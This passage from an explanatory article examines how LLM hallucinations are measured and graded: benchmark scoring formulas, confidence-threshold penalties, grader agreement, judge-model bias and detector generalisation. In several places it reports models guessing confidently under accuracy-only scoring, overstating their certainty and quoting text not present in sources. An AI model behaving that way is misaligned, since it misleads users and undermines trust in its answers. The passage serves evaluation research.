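Gao and colleagues publish these penalty rates by skill, not by whether the model hallucinated or made a knowledge error. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had a penalty rate of 28% for defining concepts and 18% for reasoning from evidence. The 28% presumably includes many misunderstood terms, and the 18% may include invented sources, but the paper doesn't match its six penalties to the nine skills, so nobody can calculate a fabrication rate from the published results. The low rates for other models are also weak evidence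 that those models seldom invent sources, because the scoring procedure doesn't include a search for the works they cite.

Scores depend heavily on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 12.99 with the standard prompt but 26.01 with instructions to cover what happened, why, when, where, how and who was involved. The new prompt contained no facts about the examinations. It probably helped by making the model cover more of the points on the list. A higher score can therefore reflect a more complete answer rather than fewer errors.

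Automatic comparison with the reference answer is even less informative. Every model that completed the test scored between 70 and 75 out of 100 on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Llama 4 Scout scored 72.68 and Gemini 73.97, although they were far apart on the historians' criteria.

### Counting right, wrong and abstained answers

Short questions don't need a list of criteria. The grader can count the answers that are correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*) and incorrect (*i*), along with the questions on which the model abstained (*a*). *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics from law to software, has three measures based on these counts:

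- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained, whatever kind of error the answer contains. The index runs from −100 to 100 and is above zero only if a model gives more right answers than wrong ones.

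The following table applies these measures to two imaginary models, P and Q, that each get 100 questions. Neither gives any partially correct answers.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 35 | 15 |
| Abstained | 5 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Correct minus wrong | 25 | 35 |
| Wrong, as a share of all answers not correct | 87.5% | 30% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 36.8% | 23.1% |

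P has higher accuracy, but Q does better on every other measure. Someone who can easily check each answer may prefer P because it gives ten more correct ones, while someone who will copy the answers into a textbook should prefer Q.

Publications use "hallucination rate" for both of the last two rows, but P's rate is 87.5% in one row and 36.8% in the other. Bang and colleagues, for instance, divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions a model attempts.

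The *AA-Omniscience* rate can also look alarming for a model that is almost always right. A model with 98 correct answers, two wrong ones and no abstentions has a hallucination rate of 100%, because all its misses were wrong answers rather than abstentions. A model with 10 correct answers, 9 wrong ones and 81 abstentions has a rate of 10%. Readers need the accuracy figure next to the rate to tell these cases apart.

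When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, at 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was right more often, 39% of the time, but its hallucination rate was 81%. These figures imply that it answered about 49% of the questions wrong, which gives an index of about −10.

Scores have since risen a great deal. The table shows results for two leading models on the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" are derived from the published ones.

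| | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Index | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |

Fable and Gemini differ in much the same way as P and Q. Fable has the highest accuracy of all the models tested, but Gemini leads on the index because it gives far fewer wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on the index.

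For the new version, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The rise from 4.8 to 54 is therefore only a rough measure of progress, but easier questions can't explain it.

Combining the measures into a single ranking requires deciding how much each one matters. According to Sebastian Raschka, the firm's broader Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. With those weights, P would score about 6.6 of the 15 points and Q 8.5. If the index counted only accuracy, P would rank higher.

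### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Many benchmarks report only accuracy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that this encourages models to make things up.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text, it can learn to make errors even if the text contains none, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

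Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. The researchers argue that the usual tests discourage this, in four steps:

1. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0.
2. If a model has a probability *q* of being right, a guess earns *q* points on average, so any chance of being right makes guessing better than abstaining.
3. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.
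4. Developers who try to improve their scores on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

A study of ten popular benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same point and adds that rewarding long, confident answers during training can make models more likely to fabricate detailed answers.

ProHist-Bench has a milder form of this problem. A correct fact earns 3 points and a wrong date loses none, so a model that is unsure of a date scores higher on average by guessing. Inventing a source risks a penalty, but the penalty applies only once, so inventing more sources after that adds no further risk.

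*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding a confidence threshold, *t*, to the instructions of existing tests. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average result of answering is then

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *q* is greater than *t*, so a model gets the best score by following the instruction. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right that Bilharz discovered the schistosomiasis worm in 1851. The table shows whether it should answer at four thresholds, and how P and Q would score for their earlier answers.

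| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average result of answering at 60% | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 25 | 35 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | −45 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −255 | −85 |

The paper gives the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. A threshold of 0 is the same as scoring by accuracy, and a threshold of 0.5 gives the same penalty as the Omniscience Index. P and Q tie at a threshold of one third, where a wrong answer loses half a point. In a real test, both models would be told the threshold and should abstain more often as it rises. Comparing their error rates at several thresholds would show whether they do.

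Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. The researchers propose telling the model the penalty for a mistake, which most earlier hallucination tests did not do. They also want to add these penalties to the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

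Penalising wrong answers can favour a model that says very little. *AA-Omniscience* acknowledges that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of the 36 tested in 2025, although it would have been useless. The most cautious real model still attempted 42% of the questions.

It is also unclear who should choose the threshold. A wrong guess may do little harm to a historian but a lot to a patient. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, which depends on the question, the application and the user. Stating the threshold in the instructions makes the test fair to the models, but a score at a threshold of 0.9 still won't suit the historian.

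The fourth step of the argument is also less secure than the others. The paper proves that guessing raises scores on these tests, but it includes no experiment showing that models guess less after developers change the scoring. Developers can also reward abstention in training, regardless of what the public tests measure.

These objections are good reasons not to rely on a single penalty, but they don't justify going back to accuracy alone. Accuracy sets the penalty for wrong answers at zero, and few people who use a model for history would agree with that. Reporting scores at two or three thresholds would let readers choose the one that fits their purpose.

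Even a well-chosen threshold doesn't separate knowledge errors from fabrications, because the wrong year "1861" and the invented person "Edwin Thackersley" receive the same penalty. A grader could penalize the invented person more heavily, but would then have to justify another weight.

### How developers count hallucinations

Developers publish system cards with new models to describe their own tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, already reports more than accuracy. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, Anthropic tested the model on three sets of factual questions without web search and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The main measure is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as in the Omniscience Index. The summary's examples of factual hallucinations include both wrong dates and invented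 events, so the score combines the two kinds of error.

A net score can also hide a change in how often a model guesses. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower. If Mythos 5.1 otherwise gave the same answers as its predecessor, slightly fewer than half of the extra answers were right. A reader who saw only the net scores would think the two models behaved almost identically.

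Anthropic also looks for a mismatch between what a model states and how sure it is. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, it reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Anthropic treats this as a question of honesty, and counting right and wrong answers would miss it whenever the uncertain answer was right.

OpenAI has used different units. Aigazine reports figures from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, an older model. The prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and a grading model with web access checked the answers.

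| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2's error rate is seven times as high when measured per response instead of per claim, because a single major error is enough for a response to count. The improvement over GPT-5.1 also depends on the unit, with the rate falling by 47% for claims and 34% for responses.

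None of these figures is directly comparable with Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% or Fable 5.1's 69%. OpenAI's prompts resemble everyday use, while Artificial Analysis chooses questions that are hard for the best models and leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so the same model could have a rate of 0.8% by one method and 69% by the other.

### What a report should publish

A report on a model's errors should publish the counts, because readers can use them to calculate any of these scores but often can't recover them from the scores. The table divides P's and Q's answers in a way that the usual scores do not. The division is invented, but the totals match the earlier example.

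| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, nothing invented | 54 | 49 |
| Correct, but with an invented detail or source | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong, with knowledge errors only | 25 | 6 |
| Wrong, with an invention | 10 | 9 |
| Abstained | 5 | 35 |

Q had a clear lead on the net score and gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as P. But 16 of P's 95 attempted answers (17%) contain an invention, compared with 10 of Q's 65 (15%), and a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Q is more selective about when to answer, but when it does answer, it invents things about as often as P. Someone choosing a model to suggest sources would need to know this, and couldn't learn it from the accuracy or the index.

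The report should give the abstention rate next to these counts and count unsupported claims separately. It should also state the rule for calling something a hallucination, the unit (claims or whole answers), the denominator, and whether the prompt invited the model to abstain. If it includes a combined score, it should give the weights and the result before any negative scores are set to zero.

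For Q, all this fits into a short statement:

> "Model Q attempted 65 of 100 closed-book history questions and abstained on 35. The prompt invited it to abstain. The model answered 50 correctly and 15 incorrectly. Ten answers, including one with a correct main answer, contained a person, event, source or quotation that does not exist. We counted these as hallucinations whether or not the model expressed doubt. Another six answers contained only knowledge errors. We separately list claims that we could not trace."

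## Measuring how reliably people and models grade across domains

The sample statement about model Q reports ten answers that contain an invention. Another grader might have counted eight or fifteen such answers in the same set. Researchers estimate this uncertainty by having two people, or a person and a judge model, grade the same answers separately. The benchmarks with history questions mainly test whether graders agree that an answer is hallucinated, and offer much less evidence on whether graders can tell an invention from a wrong fact.

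### How closely two people agree

The share of answers on which two graders agree is easy to calculate but can mislead. Suppose two historians each sort the same 100 wrong answers into knowledge errors and hallucinations.

| | Second historian: knowledge error | Second historian: hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| First historian: knowledge error | 85 | 5 |
| First historian: hallucination | 5 | 5 |

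They agree on 90 answers. But each of them calls 90 of the 100 answers knowledge errors, so they would often agree even if they handed out the labels at random in those proportions. The agreement to expect by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is low because the historians agree on only five of the 15 answers that either of them called a hallucination. If both had used each label half the time, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

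Two annotators labelled the *HalluScore* answers, and Alansari and colleagues report a kappa for each of the 17 models, from 0.94 to 0.98. For a model that hallucinated on half of the 827 questions, this means the annotators disagreed on 10 to 25 answers. That is very good agreement, but some models are separated in the ranking by fewer answers than that. Alansari and Luqman give factual hallucination rates of 57.68% for DeepSeek R1 and 57.56% for Llama 4 Maverick, a difference of one answer.

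For *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 on whether an answer is hallucinated. One expert in each subject labelled the answers, and two research assistants then reviewed the finished records, including the labels. People probably accept a label they are shown more often than they would choose it themselves, so two graders working separately might agree less. Because each subject had only one expert, we also can't tell from this figure whether two historians would agree.

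A high kappa shows that graders applied a rule in the same way, but the rule may still be wrong. Both datasets have kappas above 0.9, yet their rules give opposite labels to an answer that includes the right date but also an invented pamphlet. Graders can also make the same mistake. In *Wrong with Confidence*, both raters marked requests for clarification as wrong answers.

### Agreement on the kind of error

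Bekhouche and colleagues also measured agreement on the type of error, which is more relevant to distinguishing hallucination from knowledge error. Kappa was 0.86 for their five broad types, which include factual contradiction and factual fabrication, and 0.80 for the 22 narrower ones.

The paper explains that the narrow types require finer judgement, such as telling apart an unsupported claim, a mismatched citation, a wrong attribution and an overly specific addition. All four belong to the same broad type, context inconsistency, so confusing them would not affect a count of fabrications. Confusing a contradiction with a fabrication would change the count, but the paper doesn't report how often that happened. A single kappa for all five types could be high because the reviewers agreed on the many contradictions, even if they often disagreed on the few fabrications. The type figures also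 cover only the records with type labels, and the paper doesn't report how many there are.

Two of the paper's examples show why error types are hard to assign. One question asks which verses of the Qur'an mention shipbuilding and which prophet practised it. The model cited the wrong verses and named Moses instead of Noah. The paper lists this as wrong source attribution, which is a context inconsistency, but naming the wrong prophet also fits the definition of an entity error, which is a contradiction. Another question asks which city was the Arab Capital of Culture for 2024. The model answered Sétif in Algeria, which held the title in 2007, instead of Tripoli in Lebanon. The paper calls this a date error, though a grader could reasonably call it a wrong place. The choice in this second example doesn't affect whether the answer counts as a knowledge error or a hallucination, because both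 types are contradictions.

The other evidence on error types is weaker. Annotators checked the errors inserted for *HAD* against several criteria at once, but this measured the quality of the samples rather than agreement between people. To measure agreement on the distinction between hallucination and knowledge error, a study would need to have two graders label the same wrong answers independently, then publish the full table of their agreements and disagreements.

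Agreement on which words were wrong was similar. The passages marked by the expert and the reviewer had an average overlap of 0.83, where 1 means identical passages. Such scores can understate agreement when the passages are short. If one grader marks "1861" and the other marks "in 1861", they share four of seven characters, an overlap of 0.57, even though they found the same error.

### Judge models compared with people

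People can't label every answer in a large experiment, so researchers often check a judge model on a small sample and then use it to label the rest. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *CrossHallu*. They studied whether hallucinations in both Arabic and English can be detected from a model's internal activity. This required labels for six models' answers to three question sets, including *HalluScore*.

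GPT-4o received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It had to write one sentence of reasoning and then a label, hallucinated or not. To check the labels, the researchers drew 180 answers, and an annotator fluent in both languages graded them without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The annotator and GPT-4o agreed on 91.1% of the answers (95% confidence interval 86.7% to 95.0%), with a kappa of 0.82.

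The researchers chose a sample in which GPT-4o had labelled exactly half the answers as hallucinated, so chance agreement was 0.5 and kappa was (0.911 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.82. Real sets of answers are rarely this balanced. If GPT-4o labelled 90% of a set as hallucinated and was equally reliable with both labels, it would still agree with the annotator 91.1% of the time, but kappa would fall to about 0.62.

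The judge and the annotator also followed slightly different rules. The judge was told to label "I don't know" as not hallucinated in every case. The annotator's written rule was to use that label only for accurate and relevant answers, which "I don't know" may not be. Some of the 16 disagreements could come from this difference. The judge was also told to label a partly correct answer as hallucinated if it contains a clear factual error, while the people who labelled *HalluScore* labelled such answers as not hallucinated. GPT-4o's agreement with this annotator therefore doesn't show that it would reproduce the original human labels for *HalluScore*.

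The judge's task was also fairly easy. The models had to answer concisely, and the judge had the correct answer to compare against. It never had to name the kind of error, so it could correctly mark both the misdated discovery and the invented surgeon as wrong without distinguishing between the two kinds.

Grading the essays and explanations in ProHist-Bench is harder. Gao and colleagues compared six candidate judge models with historians on 50 answers. Both groups marked each criterion as met or not met, and the researchers calculated the correlation between their scores for single criteria and for whole answers. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relation. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average correlation, 0.77, and became the judge for the whole benchmark.

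Two sets of scores can correlate perfectly and still differ. If historians give three answers 10, 20 and 30 points and a judge gives them 20, 30 and 40, the correlation is 1, even though the judge scores every answer 10 points too high. A correlation of 0.77 is decent evidence that the judge can tell better answers from worse ones, but weaker evidence that any particular score is right. The sample was also small. For an ordinary correlation of 0.77 from 50 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.86.

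DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the 18 models that the judge graded. The graded version, DeepSeek-R1-0528, scored 26.87 and came second or third, depending on which of the two published scores for Gemini is right. A judge may prefer answers that resemble its own, and it is unlikely to notice a false belief that it shares. The paper doesn't report a check for either effect, though regrading a sample with a judge from another developer would be a simple way to do one. The choice of judge can matter a good deal. In *OpenBioRQ*, for example, the two judges disagreed on how many references led to the wrong paper.

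### Whether a judge can spot an invented source without searching

ProHist-Bench penalizes invented references, but Gao and colleagues don't describe a search tool for the judge. Without one, the judge has to rely on the materials in its prompt and its own memory.

The reference answer is of limited help because it names only the sources that the historians used. A good answer may cite others, so a title missing from the reference isn't necessarily invented. The judge's training is most useful for famous works. If it covered the standard histories of the examinations, the judge might flag a nonexistent book attributed to one of their authors. It is much less likely to have covered every local gazetteer or every article in a Chinese history journal. For these, the judge can only assess whether a title sounds plausible, and invented titles usually sound plausible.

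The judge may therefore accept an invented gazetteer because its title follows the usual pattern, or reject a real one because it is unfamiliar. Stricter instructions would reduce the first error but increase the second.

The comparison with historians provides little evidence of how well the judge detects either failure. Penalties were rare. For 14 of the 18 models, the published penalty rate was 10% or less for every skill, so a sample of 50 answers may have contained few or no invented sources. The paper also reports no separate correlation for the penalties, so a judge could score well by marking the ordinary criteria correctly, even if it missed every invented source.

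It would be easy to test directly whether a judge penalises references for being invented or for being obscure. An evaluator could take 100 answers, add an invented reference to half of them and an equally obscure real one to the other half, and count how often the judge applies the penalty in each group. A judge that penalises 40 of the 50 answers with invented references and 30 of the 50 with real ones is mostly reacting to obscurity.

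Letting the judge search would help only if it searched the right collection. Gao and colleagues gave the tested models passages from Chinese Wikipedia and found that these often contained noise or too little relevant information. When they increased the number of passages from 10 to 100, the average score of Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell from 27.35 to 25.51. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge would face the same shortage of material. It would need library catalogues and bibliographies instead of an encyclopedia, and it could still misread what it found. When GPT-5 checked legal citations, for example, it quoted sentences that weren't on the page.

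### How a few misread errors distort a small count

Even a judge that is usually right can badly miscount inventions, because they are often much rarer than knowledge errors. The table shows two imaginary models, R and S. The judge recognises 80% of inventions and mistakes 5% of knowledge errors for inventions. For simplicity, each wrong answer contains only one kind of error.

| | Model R | Model S |
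|---|---|---|
| Answers with a knowledge error | 100 | 300 |
| Answers with an invention | 10 | 10 |
| Inventions the judge recognises | 8 | 8 |
| Knowledge errors the judge calls inventions | 5 | 15 |
| Inventions in the published count | 13 | 23 |

The judge labels about 94% of the wrong answers correctly for both models. Each model hallucinated ten times, but the published count of hallucinations is almost twice as high for S as for R. The whole difference comes from S getting more dates and names wrong, and most of the answers counted as hallucinations for S are knowledge errors.

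If the judge's error rates are known, a grader can correct the count. Let *n* be the published number of inventions, *m* the number of wrong answers of both kinds, *s* the share of inventions that the judge recognises and *e* the share of knowledge errors that it misreads. The estimated true number is

*x* = (*n* − *em*) / (*s* − *e*)

For S, this gives (23 − 0.05 × 310) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10, and the formula gives 10 for R as well.

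However, the correction is sensitive to small errors in *e*. If the grader had estimated *e* as 3% instead of 5%, the result for S would be about 18. To tell 3% from 5%, a person would have to check many hundreds of knowledge errors, and samples the size of those in *CrossHallu* or ProHist-Bench are too small.

It is usually better for a person to check every answer the judge labels an invention. For S, looking up those 23 items removes the 15 false alarms. It doesn't catch the two inventions the judge missed, so the person should also check a random sample of the other wrong answers. They should sample the answers marked correct too, since a correct date can come with an invented source.

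### How detectors do on new questions

A detector has a harder task than a judge with a reference answer, because it must predict from the question and answer alone whether the answer is hallucinated. In *Halluscoring 2026*, Alansari and colleagues limited the competing detectors to models with at most 13 billion parameters and banned search. The winning detector's area under the ROC curve (AUC-ROC, where guessing would score 50) fell from 94.13 in development to 77.17 on the unseen test questions.

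The published dataset sizes support the organisers' view that the test questions were harder. The development set had 1,300 answers to 900 questions. Each *HalluScore* question came with five answers and each *HalluTruthQA-4K* question with one, so 500 answers must have come from *HalluScore* and 800 from *HalluTruthQA-4K*. The test used only *HalluScore*.

A second contest tested detectors on answers from models they had not seen in training, using only *HalluScore* for both development and testing. The same team's detector's score fell much less, from 79.21 to 74.50, and the winning detector's score rose slightly, from 75.80 to 76.70. The large fall in the first contest was therefore probably due more to the change of dataset than to the questions being new.

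The fall may have another cause besides the harder questions and the datasets' conflicting labelling rules. By the same arithmetic, the training, development and test sets contain 621, 100 and 206 *HalluScore* questions. These add up to 927, but the dataset has only 827, so unless the published sizes are wrong, about 100 questions appear in two of the sets. The organisers state that the training and test questions are separate, so the repeated questions are probably in the development set. If they were also in the training set, the detectors had already seen some of the answers on which they scored so well.

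Detectors did better when they could compare an answer with alternatives. In another part of the competition, they had to decide whether an answer was hallucinated and then pick the correct answer from six candidates, with both steps counting equally toward the score. In one version they saw the candidates before the first decision, and in the other only afterwards. Seeing them earlier raised the average score by about 4 points out of 100 for Islamic knowledge and about 10 points for the set with all four subjects. The strongest team gained only about 2 points on each set, and one team did slightly worse on Islamic knowledge. Graders who have a reference answer should still give it to the judge.

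A high F1 score can hide a useless detector. Many studies report F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. In *CrossHallu*, one detector for the model Phi-4-mini had an F1 score of 97.8 on *HalluScore* but an AUC-ROC of 38.2, which is worse than guessing. Flagging every answer would give the same F1 score if about 96% of the answers were hallucinated. *CrossHallu* therefore uses AUC-ROC as its main measure.

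### Comparing subjects

Bekhouche and colleagues asked one model, Fanar-1-9B, 1,000 questions in each of four subjects. The table gives the share of answers they counted as hallucinated, meaning those with any false or unsupported claim. The third column gives the average number of marked passages per hallucinated answer.

| Subject | Hallucinated answers | Faulty passages per hallucinated answer | Most common type of passage | What graders have to verify |
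|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 35.3% | 1.1 | Contradiction, 79.8% | Chronology, people, places and events |
| Science | 46.4% | 1.1 | Contradiction, 92.6% | Definitions, measurements and causes |
| Geography | 47.5% | 1.7 | Contradiction, 59.1% | Places, borders, quantities and spatial relations |
| Islamic knowledge | 49.7% | 1.4 | Context inconsistency, 60.9% | Verses, sayings of the Prophet, scholars' opinions and attributions |

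History has the lowest hallucination rate, and the differences between the other three subjects could be due to chance. The association between subject and hallucination is weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.112 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

This doesn't show that models know history better than science, because a different expert wrote and labelled the questions in each subject. The historian may have written easier questions or been more lenient. Hallucinations were also more common on longer questions (77.7% for those of more than 20 words, compared with 39.0% for those of six to ten), but the paper doesn't compare question length between subjects.

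In *HalluScore*, by contrast, Alansari and Luqman found that 14 of the 17 models had a higher factual hallucination rate on historical questions than on the whole set. Fanar-1-9B's rate, for example, was 84.17% on historical questions and 79.32% overall. Since *HalluScore* defines history broadly and favours difficult questions, the contrast suggests that a subject's difficulty in a benchmark depends heavily on who chose the questions and how.

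The types of error vary more between subjects than the error rates do. In geography, 28.7% of the faulty passages are fabrications, compared with 11.1% across all subjects. If these percentages cover all 2,419 marked passages, geography accounts for about 231 of the 269 fabrications. That leaves at most 38 for history, so at most 3.8% of the history answers contain a fabrication, although 35.3% count as hallucinated. On the same assumption, history has about 318 contradictions. A judge that mistook 5% of these for fabrications would add about 16 false cases to the 38 or fewer real ones.

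The number for history may be low partly because it is hard to prove that a historical detail was invented. An annotator with a good atlas can be fairly sure that a region doesn't exist, but one who can't find a minor official in the sources may prefer to call the claim unsupported, which this scheme counts as context inconsistency.

Religious texts allow a much firmer decision. The Qur'an has a fixed text, so a grader can look up any verse. In the benchmark *IslamicEval* (2025), as Bekhouche and colleagues describe it, experts mark each quotation from the Qur'an or the hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds) as correct or incorrect, and for incorrect ones they either supply the standard wording or note that no valid correction exists. This comes close to distinguishing knowledge error from hallucination, because an invented verse, unlike a misquoted one, has no correction. The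 method won't work for a lost letter, but it should work for laws, treaties and other historical texts that survive in a standard edition.

In medicine, Topaz and colleagues could identify invented citations by checking whether the cited titles appeared in the indexes, but this test doesn't work for medical claims. Because a wrong dose can be more dangerous than an invented article, medical graders should also record the possible harm separately from the kind of error.

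Law poses a different problem because a statement can be true in one country and false in another. Alansari and Luqman dropped the subject from *HalluScore* because national legislation, regulation and interpretations of Islamic law vary across the Arab region. They feared that no single reference answer would be right and that annotators would label the same answer inconsistently. A benchmark limited to one legal system could avoid much of this by naming the country and the date in every question. For example, "What is the minimum age of marriage?" has no single answer, but it usually has one if the question specifies a country and a date, such as 1 January 2020.

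Historical terms need the same care, because an institution may keep its name while its function changes. A question about the metropolitan examination should name the dynasty, or graders may disagree over an answer that is right for the Qing but wrong for the Song.

### Historical faults that fit neither label

In their case studies, Gao and colleagues found that models answering historical questions often reached a conclusion without a complete chain of evidence or a correct timeline to support it. Such an answer can be faulty even if every sentence is true and nothing is invented. For example, if a model lists three real reforms and concludes that the first caused the third, a grader who checks claims one by one may find only that the causal claim is unsupported and miss that the whole argument has no evidence.

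Sources that may be biased raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a model accurately quotes a victorious general's chronicle and presents its figure for the enemy dead as established fact. The figure may be right, but a historian would still object because generals had reasons to exaggerate. Calling the answer a hallucination would wrongly suggest that the model made something up, and graders would need evidence that the figure is wrong to call it a knowledge error.

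Anachronism is only sometimes a factual error. "The candidates wrote their essays on typewriters in 1781" is a contradicted claim. An answer that explains an official's career in terms of modern political parties misrepresents how people at the time understood their loyalties, even if it contains no false date or name. ProHist-Bench would probably penalise this as an unsuitable analogy, which it counts as a hallucination, but the answer is a poor fit for the definition of hallucination as a claim without a factual basis.

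Graders can keep these faults out of both counts by adding a third category for reasoning and the use of sources. They will probably agree less often on this category, because deciding whether an interpretation is anachronistic takes more judgement than looking up a year. The 0.77 correlation for the ProHist-Bench judge includes criteria for reasoning from evidence, but the paper doesn't report how closely the judge matched the historians on those criteria alone.

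Grading reliability may also vary between historical periods. Gao and colleagues report that the best models scored above 30 on well-documented dynasties such as the Tang, Song and Ming, but that scores often dropped sharply for the Liao and Jin, which left fewer texts. Graders also have fewer texts to check answers against for those periods, so measuring their agreement only on answers about the Song will show little about how reliable their labels are for the Liao.
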